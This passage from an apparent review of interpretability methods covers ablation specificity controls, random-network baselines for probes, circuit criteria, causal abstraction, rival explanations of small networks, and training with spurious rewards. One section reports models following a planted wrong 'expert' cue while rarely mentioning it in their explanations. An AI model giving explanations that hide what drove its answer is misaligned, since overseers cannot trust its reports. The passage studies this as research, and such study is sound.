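But this doesn't explain all of the variation. Miller and colleagues also found that the score rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, and no one studying GPT-2 is asking about that number. If an explanation holds with seven sentences per template but fails with seventy, it is fragile in the ordinary sense.

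Later work extended the concern from scoring circuits to finding them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) analysed the variance of an automated discovery method, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this line of work as finding that circuits vary with minor experimental choices. It recommends that researchers repeat the search with different random seeds, datasets and settings, and report the range of circuits they find.

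The limit Joshi and colleagues put on the refusal experiment also applies to circuits. A change in behaviour after one ablation doesn't rule out that another part of the model can produce the behaviour.

### Is the effect specific?

An effect can be large and appear under every reasonable choice of ablation, yet have little to do with the explanation offered for it. Almost any large enough disturbance will change a model's output, so a large change doesn't show that the altered activity carried the information in question. To check whether it did, a researcher needs a specificity control, which is a comparison intervention built the same way but without the variable under test.

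The most thorough recent example is *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026), which examines whether a model uses the actual cause of its answer at all when explaining that answer. This is hard to study when nobody knows the cause, so Eftekharizadeh planted one. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions began with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option.

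The cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B, compared with the same questions without it. When the models then had to explain the answer, they mentioned the expert in only 1.8, 0.4 and 6.4 percent of cases respectively. But a model could use the cue in producing its explanation without naming it, so we can't tell from the text alone whether it did.

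Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for directions associated with the cue. The activations at one point in a network are a list of numbers, which we can picture as a position in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a pattern in which the numbers change together. Eftekharizadeh ran each question twice, with the expert naming a different wrong option each time, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. A simple linear model then estimated a direction for each pair of options from these differences.

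In Llama-3.2-3B, the estimates accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the differences on questions not used in the fitting (R² = 0.95). By the usual standards, this is excellent evidence that the model represents which option the expert named.

Next came the ablation. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is a direction of length one, then ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the extent of *h* along *v*, and the edit

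*h* → *h* − ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ *v*

erases that component and leaves the rest alone. Eftekharizadeh made this edit at the last token of the question and answer prompt, then measured the change in the model's predictions for the first word of its explanation. The answer to be explained stayed fixed throughout, so the edit could affect only the explanation. On the scale used, 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as actually having the expert name the other option.

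Erasing the recovered direction had an effect of 0.0028 (95 percent interval 0.0022 to 0.0035). This is only 0.28 percent of the effect of actually changing the cue, but it is clearly above zero.

The first control was a random direction, drawn to match how activations at that point typically vary. The recovered direction had a reliably larger effect than this control in all three repetitions, and many papers would have reported only this comparison. The second control repeated the fitting procedure after scrambling the labels for which option the expert had named. Erasing the resulting direction had an effect of between 0.0017 and 0.0022, or 61 to 76 percent of the recovered direction's effect, calculated from unrounded values.

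Eftekharizadeh required in advance that the control's share of the effect be below half, even at the upper end of its 95 percent interval. The result failed this test because the control, a direction fitted without information about which cue was which, reproduced most of the cue direction's apparent effect.

A larger disturbance from the scrambled direction can't explain this. Erasing a direction removes however much of it is present, so directions of equal length can still produce edits of different sizes. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the edits and found that the typical scrambled edit was 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real one.

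The scrambled control also has weaknesses. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that scrambling changed which pairs of options the fitting procedure compared. The scrambled direction is also a mixture of real differences between cues, so erasing it may remove some information about the cue and make the test stricter than intended. In two of the three repetitions, the real direction's effect was still reliably larger than the scrambled one's. The result is compatible with a small effect that is specific to the cue, on top of a larger one that isn't.

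A similar problem arose with activation patching in Qwen3-1.7B. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the explanation by 0.194 when the copied activations came from a run with the same cue and by 0.189 when they came from a run with a different cue, so the movement alone doesn't show that the explanation uses the cue. Much of the movement occurred because the texts were misaligned, so activations from the cue sentence were copied onto unrelated words. After a correction for this, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

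### Why a failed control means "not established"

These results do not show that the models' explanations ignore the cue. Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, which is well justified, a failed control supports only the verdict "not established".

Each test covered one route by which the cue might influence the explanation. The erased direction was at one position in one early layer, selected because the cue was easiest to read there, but the model may use it elsewhere. The cue might also act through several positions at once, or in a form that no single direction captures. Redundancy can also make a null result misleading. In the toy example, removing head A alone or head B alone changes nothing, even though the model uses both.

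A failed test can still limit how large an effect could plausibly be along the route it covers. The interval for the patching experiment is compatible with a cue-specific effect about 2 percent as large as that of a real cue change, but hard to reconcile with one 20 percent as large. This limit doesn't apply to routes the experiment didn't test.

The remaining models failed in different ways. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the recovered direction had no detectable effect, so a control had nothing to reproduce. In Qwen3-8B, one type of edit had a statistically significant effect, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of actually changing the cue.

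A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed. The successful edit replaced the component along the cue direction with the value it would have had under the other cue, rather than erasing it. Its effect was 0.00047, and both controls had much smaller effects. However, the real edit was about three times as large as the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the random one, so its size might explain the difference. In all four models, changing the option the expert names also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer being explained, and the experiment can't separate the two. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass and both alternative explanations, and left the criterion unchanged.

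Passing a control establishes an explanation only if the comparison was fair and the manipulation changed nothing except what the explanation is about. An explanation that fails a control may still be correct.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A stricter control applies the same analysis to a network that cannot contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time identified regions of the salmon's brain as responding to the task, because it tested so many small regions that some passed by chance.

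The counterpart in AI is a network with random weights, which has the right architecture but no training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists earlier studies in which many of the main interpretability methods, including circuit discovery, produced plausible explanations of such networks. Its own experiments concern probes, which are small classifiers used to predict some property of the text from a model's activations.

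One experiment used BERT, a language model from Google, and 1,000 film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model could tell positive reviews from negative ones far better than chance. The analysis then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and calculated how surprising the trained model's score would be if training had made no difference:

p = (1 + number of untrained copies that score at least as high) ÷ (100 + 1)

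A layer that beat all 100 copies would get a p-value of about 0.01. No layer of the trained model differed significantly from the untrained copies, although the later layers came closer to doing so.

The untrained copies did well because "terrible" and "wonderful" enter the network as different lists of numbers, and random layers scramble this difference without destroying it. The probe learns to read a difference that was already in the input. Comparing a probe's accuracy with guessing therefore doesn't separate what the model has computed from what could be read off the words alone.

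The same control gave a different result for the location of places. In Pythia-160m, a probe on the numbers the model assigns to place names, before any layer has processed them, predicts latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. When those numbers passed through random layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. In the trained model it rose slightly, and by the final layers the gap between the two was far too large to be chance. Training had therefore improved the prediction, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

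These experiments don't show that ablation results are equally vulnerable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* relies on other studies for that claim, and it attributes the problem to a different cause. Probes go wrong mainly because many classifiers fit the same data, whereas ablation and patching go wrong mainly because large networks contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can all pass. Correcting for the number of tests was enough to deal with the salmon, but it doesn't help here, and neither does collecting more data of the same kind. A wider range of interventions does help, as in the example of the redundant heads.

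*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that most improvements in method so far, such as limits on probe complexity and comparisons with random baselines, are themselves statistical controls that researchers introduced one method at a time. This is its answer to the objection that these faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will remove them. The answer is fair for probes but less persuasive for ablation, where a new kind of intervention can separate explanations that no statistical correction could.

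Comparison with an untrained network is also a weak test for an explanation of a capability, as the paper acknowledges. The paper suggests less drastic alternatives, such as randomising a single block of a trained model or using a copy saved partway through training. If a probe could read the type of a competition problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B much better than from 100 untrained copies, that would be good evidence that training had built this information into the model. It would still take an intervention to find out whether the model uses the information to solve the problem.

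## When is a mechanistic account correct, and can rival accounts pass the same tests?

A mechanistic explanation has to identify both the parts of a network that produce a capability and the procedure those parts carry out. Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small with their 26-head circuit. To judge such an explanation, we need criteria for the circuit and for the procedure, and some idea of how many other explanations would meet them.

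### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full model and C a proposed circuit. F(C) is the average performance that remains when a researcher ablates everything outside C, and F(M) is the performance of the intact model. For GPT-2 small, performance is the logit difference. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone performs like the full model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
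- Completeness: the circuit and the model still perform alike after the same damage. For every subset K of C, |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small, where C ∖ K means C without K.
- Minimality: every part of the circuit matters. For each part v, there is some set K of other parts such that removing v on top of K makes a large difference, so |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large.

Completeness tests whether a circuit leaves out redundant components. Suppose a model has two redundant heads, A and B, and either one alone gives the full logit difference of 4. The circuit {A} is then perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete, because removing A drops the circuit's score to 0, while the model still has B and scores 4. The circuit {A, B} is complete, because removing heads from it has the same effect as removing them from the model. It is also minimal, because once either head is removed, removing the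 other lowers the score from 4 to 0.

Researchers can rarely test completeness on every subset of a circuit, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same job, and found only small gaps. They then ran a search that built up K one step at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's normal logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own definition, although it had seemed complete on the first two kinds of subset.

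The criteria also conflict. Completeness favours including every backup head, whereas minimality favours leaving out anything that makes no difference. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a common minimality test, in which researchers ablate random components of the circuit and check whether behaviour changes significantly. Backup heads can fail this test because removing one from an otherwise intact circuit may change very little. The definition with K avoids this problem by letting researchers remove other heads first. However, minimality then excludes fewer heads, because a head passes if it matters in at least one damaged version of the circuit. Wang and colleagues counted an effect of 1 percent of the normal logit difference as enough.

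Faithfulness can conflict with completeness too. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. The 26-head circuit, which includes more of the heads the model uses, was off by 0.46. Someone choosing by faithfulness alone would pick the smaller circuit, even though removing heads at random easily shows that it is incomplete.

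### Swapping values between a network and an algorithm

These criteria concern which parts belong in the circuit. The usual test of the procedure those parts carry out relies on causal abstraction, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines formally. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network.

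We can work through this by hand with a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the inputs a and b. The network has two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂, which counts as 1 if it is above 0.5 and as 0 otherwise

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
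| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two algorithms each compute OR (whether at least one input is 1) and AND (whether both inputs are 1). Algorithm 1 answers 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. Algorithm 2 answers 1 if OR and AND have different values. Both give the right answer for all four inputs. We map h₁ to OR, which is 1 whenever h₁ is at least 1, and h₂ to AND.

We can tell the algorithms apart by running the network on a base input of 0 and 0, but replacing h₂ with its value on a source input of 1 and 1. The base input gives h₁ = 0 and the source input gives h₂ = 1, so the output is 0 − 2 = −2, which counts as 0. The same swap in the algorithms gives OR = 0 and AND = 1. Algorithm 1 then outputs 0, matching the network, while Algorithm 2 outputs 1. No ordinary input can reveal this difference, because AND is never 1 when OR is 0.

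Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. With n possible inputs there are n² pairs of a base b and a source s:

IIA = (1/n²) × the number of pairs (b, s) for which the two outputs match after the swap

For the AND variable, Algorithm 1 agrees with the network on all 16 pairs, an IIA of 100 percent. Algorithm 2 agrees on 15, or 94 percent. With larger sets of inputs, researchers usually test a random sample of pairs, so they can easily miss a disagreement that depends on a rare combination of values.

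### Marr's levels and a single attention head

Researchers can make several claims about the same part of a network, and each claim needs its own kind of evidence. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and how physical parts carry out that procedure. The table applies these levels to one of the name movers in GPT-2 small.

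| Level | Claim about the head | Evidence that fits the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | It helps the model predict the indirect object | Replacing what the head sends to the output causes a large drop in the logit difference |
| Procedure | Earlier heads steer it away from the repeated name, and it copies the other one | Changing the signals from earlier heads changes which name the model prefers |
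| Implementation | Its weights copy whichever name it attends to | Applying its weights directly to a name puts that name in the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, against less than 20 percent for an average head |

Evidence at one level doesn't settle the other levels. The drop in the logit difference shows that the head matters for the task, but several procedures would produce the same drop. The weights show that the head copies whichever name it attends to, but not why it attends to Mary instead of John.

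To find out why, Wang and colleagues altered the signals that the name movers receive. These signals could carry the repeated name itself or the position where it first appeared. When the signals indicated the wrong position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model scored the wrong name above the right one. When the signals indicated the wrong name but the right position, the difference fell only to 1.77. The name and the position therefore both matter, and position matters more, which removing the head could not have shown.

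The proposed procedure also predicts when the model will make errors. If the model relies on finding a repeated name, repeating both names should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 percent of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned the other name instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent. This is good evidence that the model uses repetition, but any rival procedure that uses repetition would predict the same result.

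### Counting every explanation of a small network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine a single value for each of its parameters. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the criteria for success. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate.

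Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. They searched for explanations in the two ways interpretability researchers commonly use: finding a circuit and then interpreting its neurons, or proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

To search for circuits, they listed every subset of neurons and connections that joins the inputs to the output, ran each one as a separate network, and kept those with perfect accuracy. They then searched each circuit layer by layer for logic gates (such as AND and OR) that matched each neuron's activity. To search for algorithms, they took two logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps with an IIA of 100 percent. They counted only the broadest version of each match.

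| What might have been unique | What they found |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits with perfect accuracy |
| The interpretation of a given circuit | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Both algorithms they tried fit the network perfectly |
| The location of a given algorithm | 159 perfect matches across the two algorithms |

The search for circuits therefore yielded 45,543 explanations of a network that computes a single logic gate. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they aim to explain the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They judged most of the explanations they found incompatible.

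In another of their XOR networks, two interpretations of one neuron fit equally well. The neuron receives input from two others. One acts as NAND, which is 1 unless both of the original inputs are 1, and the other as NOR, which is 1 only if both are 0. The neuron might compute the OR of these two values, or it might copy the NAND. The two interpretations differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which never happens in normal use.

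An interchange intervention could force that combination and might break the tie. In the same network, the search for circuits found 114,230 interpretations, whereas the search for algorithms, which used such interventions, found a match for only 4 of the 56 formulas it tried. The two searches count different things, but the results suggest that stronger tests eliminate many rivals and can still leave more than one.

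The large counts also overstate the disagreement because the enumeration treats a circuit and a slightly larger one that contains it as two explanations. It also requires only faithfulness, whereas a completeness test would reject circuits that leave out a working backup. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the sparsest circuit, but simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments either. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to dismiss a very different account.

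They repeated the searches with other logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches for an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks for which they found no explanation. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. When one network had to learn several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling significantly after four gates.

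### Two explanations of group multiplication

Researchers have also arrived at rival explanations, without setting out to, for the same kind of network, one that learns to combine shuffles. Given two shuffles of five objects, the network has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 shuffles, which make 14,400 pairs. Mathematicians call this set of shuffles the group S₅, and combining them is group multiplication.

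Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks turn shuffles into matrices and multiply them. The idea is easiest to see with addition on a clock with n hours, where each hour k corresponds to a rotation by 2πk/n. Rotating by a, then by b, then back by c gives a matrix whose trace, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, is 2cos(2π(a + b − c)/n). The trace is largest when the rotations cancel, which happens when c is the sum of a and b. For S₅, the most important matrices are four by four, but the right answer still has the largest trace.

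Four kinds of evidence supported this account. Two patterns predicted by the matrices explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. The weights that read the inputs were almost entirely look-up tables of the matrices. Chughtai and colleagues could also recover the product of the two matrices almost exactly from the hidden neurons. Removing the component for the product of the four-by-four matrices raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than the roughly 4.8 it would get by guessing, while removing the components that the account treats as noise did no harm.

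*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) proposed a different mechanism for the same task. A coset is a block of related shuffles, such as the 24 that send the second object to fourth place. On this account, each neuron is nearly inactive when the answer belongs to its block, and otherwise activates and raises the scores of answers outside the block. Together, many neurons eliminate every answer except one. The paper warns that more than one theory can fit the same observations.

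Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe these mechanisms as mutually inconsistent. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the observations behind them were compatible. Every network they examined had both the matrix structure and the coset structure, and both accounts were incomplete. The matrix account did not explain how the hidden neurons multiply matrices. The coset account allowed many choices of weights, including some that would make the network perform badly.

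Their own account connects the two earlier descriptions. In the main case, the network learns five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, and the matrix for each shuffle rearranges these vectors just as the shuffle rearranges the objects. The hidden neurons cover all 25 pairs of vectors. A neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they satisfy both descriptions.

This account also explains why the networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size, which had been a puzzle in the earlier work. The common set needs 5 vectors and therefore at least 25 neurons, whereas the rarer one needs 10 vectors and at least 100 neurons.

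To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the real network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates its margin, which is how strongly it favours each right answer. It then calculates how far the real network could depart from the ideal. The real network must be right whenever the margin is larger than that departure. An explanation that captures the mechanism should give a high guaranteed accuracy in less time than checking every input would take.

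| Basis for the guarantee, over 100 networks | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |
| Account of Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 percent, but it was near 100 percent for about half of the networks and zero for the rest. Many of the networks at zero departed from the proposed mechanism, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks, although all the networks had the same design and learned the same task.

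A guarantee of zero doesn't refute the coset account, because the program may have made overly pessimistic assumptions about whatever the account left open. The result on causal interventions is more worrying for other research. The coset paper had used a series of these interventions to support its account. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network where that account cannot be correct, and the results still favored it. They conclude that such interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it.

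### Maps that are too flexible

In the XOR example, each variable corresponded to one neuron. In larger networks, a variable may be spread across many neurons, so researchers search for it with an alignment map. The map converts the activations into new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of these between runs, and the inverse map converts the result back. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This restriction relies on the hypothesis that networks store information linearly, which may not always be true.

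Sutter and colleagues proved that, without the restriction, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as pieces of text are. Every layer must preserve all information about the input and be able to lead to every possible output. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task.

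Roughly, a flexible enough map can act as a look-up table. It can identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose new activations that make the rest of the network produce that output. The match is then perfect because the map performs the procedure that the explanation attributes to the network.

The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find them. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights and the task with Mary and John. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded which of the two names was repeated. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100 percent on models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can.

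With linear maps, IIA on the largest model rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task, as a useful test's score should. That is a practical reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify the preference formally. Even with a linear map, IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

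Testing a flexible map on names it wasn't trained on is a better safeguard. In another experiment that did this, IIA was low because the map had learned something about particular names instead of a procedure that works for any name. Researchers who report a high IIA should therefore also report IIA on new kinds of input and on an untrained copy of the network.

### Do these results apply to language models?

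The networks that Méloux and colleagues studied are very different from language models. XOR has only four inputs on which rival explanations could make different predictions, whereas a researcher can test a language model on thousands of prompts. A language model also does many tasks with the same weights, and the number of explanations fell when small networks learned several logic gates. But that number rose steeply with network size, and nobody knows which effect is stronger at the scale of a language model.

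Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, which were as small as the XOR network, and found 3,209 there. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This shows that more realistic data doesn't remove the problem, but we can learn little from it about how the number of circuits depends on network size.

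There is more direct evidence that rival accounts of language models can pass the same test. The 26-head circuit and the smaller one are both faithful to GPT-2 small, and flexible maps fit an algorithm to Pythia models that couldn't do the task. So it is reasonable to expect a language model's circuit to have rivals when faithfulness or IIA is the only test. There is no comparable evidence that there are thousands of rivals, or that they would pass a broader set of tests.

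Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. That is a fair demand of the many papers that refer to "the circuit" for a task, but a paper that claims only to have found a circuit that reproduces the behaviour doesn't need to meet it.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps us predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable and cite a dispute about alignment maps as an example. Critics had argued that swapping activations can work by switching on a pathway that is dormant in normal use, so a successful swap can misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still let them predict and manipulate the model. Both sides can be right, because an explanation can be useful for prediction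 and control without describing how the model normally works.

Like any appeal to usefulness, this reply works best for purposes close to the tests already done. Two accounts that predict the same scores for a model can still predict different side effects from editing a particular attention head.

Another reply is to accept a set of equivalent explanations instead of a single one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two explanations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They estimate whether two models share an explanation without identifying it. They create variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour, then check whether one model's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If the two models share an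 explanation, there should be no consistent difference, and the score should be close to 1.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Scores were high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. For the task with Mary and John, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families, but the comparison relied on those studies to decide which parts to change.

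These results suggest that if the evidence can't determine which sorting procedure a network uses, a researcher can reasonably make the weaker claim that it sorts. But the rival explanations of an XOR network aren't equivalent just because they fit the same network, since another network might fit only one of them. Grouping them together anyway would leave little more than the claim that the network computes XOR.

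The most promising approach is to use several criteria together, as Méloux and colleagues recommend. Others would add explanatory virtues such as simplicity. The criteria help most when they rule out different kinds of mistake. Testing for completeness can reveal a missing backup, and swapping values can reveal that an algorithm is right only on ordinary inputs. Testing with new names can show that a map has memorised the old ones, and an accuracy guarantee fails when an account leaves too much unexplained. Passing several faithfulness tests on similar prompts protects much less against error, because an incomplete circuit could pass them all for the same reason.

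## What ties a capability to the training that produced it?

An origin explanation attributes a capability to something in the model's training. Researchers test it by comparing models whose training differed, and some of these comparisons support much stronger conclusions than others.

### Four kinds of comparison

The table lists the usual designs from strongest to weakest.

| Design | What the researcher compares | What it can establish | Main weakness |
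|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Models from the same starting point, with and without the suspected ingredient | The ingredient changes the capability under this training recipe | Something else in the training may be able to replace it |
| Checkpoints | Copies of one model from before and after a stretch of training | Something in that stretch produced the capability | Several things usually change at once |
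| Influence estimates | The calculated effect of leaving out particular examples | Which examples deserve a retraining test | The calculation is an approximation |
| Finished models | Models from different developers | Capability and training history go together | The models differ in almost everything |

Retraining comes first because the researcher decides what differs between the two groups of models. Each group needs several runs because networks with the same design and data can learn different things, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments. Like ablation, retraining can miss a cause when another could take its place. If worked solutions and textbook chapters are each enough to teach algebra, a model trained without one of them will still learn algebra from the other.

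Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. When a capability appears between two checkpoints, something in that stretch of training produced it. But the later copy has also had more training, and developers often change the data and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) at the same time.

An influence estimate predicts the result of retraining without doing it. For a model with *n* training examples, leaving out example *z* changes the error on a test question by roughly

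(1/n) × g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Each g is a gradient, the direction of weight change that would raise the error on that example fastest, and H describes how the training error curves around the final weights. The formula assumes that leaving out *z* barely moves the weights, so it can mislead when the training text contains a thousand copies of one problem. Each copy can have almost no estimated influence even if leaving out all of them would have a large effect.

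Repeating a large model's pre-training is very expensive, so most retraining experiments repeat only a short, late stage. For example, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, repeated reinforcement learning on one checkpoint of OLMo-2, a model with seven billion weights whose developers publish its training data and many of its checkpoints. They replaced every question in the training prompts with random tokens. In 32 runs, the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, and in another 32 they contained only random tokens.

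The checkpoint scored 20.5 percent on real problems before this training. The best run with the instruction ended at 68.5 percent, while no evaluation in any run without it went above 23 percent. A best run is weak evidence about a typical one, and a single lucky run could have fallen in either group. But Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so luck is an unlikely explanation and the instruction probably matters.

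It is more surprising that the model improved at all, because the questions were gibberish and its attempts were rewarded at random.

### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of maths problems, using several reward rules. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH500.

| An attempt earned a reward if | Gain on MATH500 (points) | Final score (%) |
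|---|---|---|
| Its answer was correct | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| It matched the most common of the original model's 64 answers | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| It matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| A coin toss came up heads | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| It put anything at all in an answer box | 13.8 | 63.2 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have produced the 21.4-point gain in the usual way, by showing the model which answers were right. Correct rewards added another 7.7 points, so they may still have taught the model something. Shao and colleagues also tried reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and the model still gained 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. With a probability of zero, its score didn't change.

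Training with random rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo-2 models, and it made some worse. This only compares finished models, but it suggests that Qwen2.5's gain from random rewards depends on something it acquired in pre-training.

Shao and colleagues identify a habit of reasoning in code as one candidate for the link between a capability and its training. Before reinforcement learning, 65 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH500 contained Python. The model couldn't run programs, so it wrote both the program and its supposed output. Answers with code were correct 60.9 percent of the time. For answers without code, the paper reports both 28.0 and 35.0 percent, but only 28.0 is consistent with the overall score of 49.4. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent.

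These figures alone don't show that code helps, because the model might use code mostly on easier problems. Shao and colleagues therefore forced every answer to begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. With no further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same sentence reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. So code contributes to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's success, and the benefit is specific to models that already use code well.

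Shao and colleagues also tested the opposite change by rewarding only answers without Python. The gain from the answer-box rule disappeared, but the gain from rewarding wrong answers shrank only on benchmarks harder than MATH500. Code therefore can't be the whole explanation, and they present it as one example of a useful habit that training can make more frequent, along with avoiding repetition.

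None of this explains how a coin toss could favour a good habit over a bad one.

### How noise could push in one direction

The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of attempts at each problem and gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If coin tosses reward four attempts out of eight, those four have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. GRPO then makes the tokens in the rewarded attempts more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. Shao and colleagues point out that if most of the rewarded attempts are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, so the increases and decreases cancel on average. Random rewards therefore can't help just because most of the attempts they reward are correct.

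Their proposed explanation is clipping, a rule that limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. GRPO stops raising or lowering a token's probability once it has moved a set fraction, such as 20 percent, from its value when the model wrote the attempts. *Reasoning or Memorization?* uses two tokens to show why this can favour common behaviour.

| Starting probability | Lower limit | Upper limit | Effect of random pushes |
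|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 | Tends to drift upwards |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Little drift either way |

If random pushes take the first token's probability below 0.68, clipping blocks further pushes down but still allows pushes up, so the probability tends to recover. Clipping doesn't correct upward pushes in the same way, because no probability can reach the upper limit of 1.02. The second token's probability can reach both of its limits, so the corrections roughly cancel. Over many updates, the model should do more of whatever it already did with high probability, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes writing code.

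Shao and colleagues tested this by retraining without clipping. They either switched it off or made only one update per batch, so that the probabilities could not drift before the update. With clipping, random rewards raised the MATH500 score by about 21 points. Without it, neither the score nor the frequency of code reliably increased over 650 steps. However, training without clipping was erratic, and some runs with other random seeds reached high scores. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the original paper, but in the February 2026 revision they give clipping as their explanation and add that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

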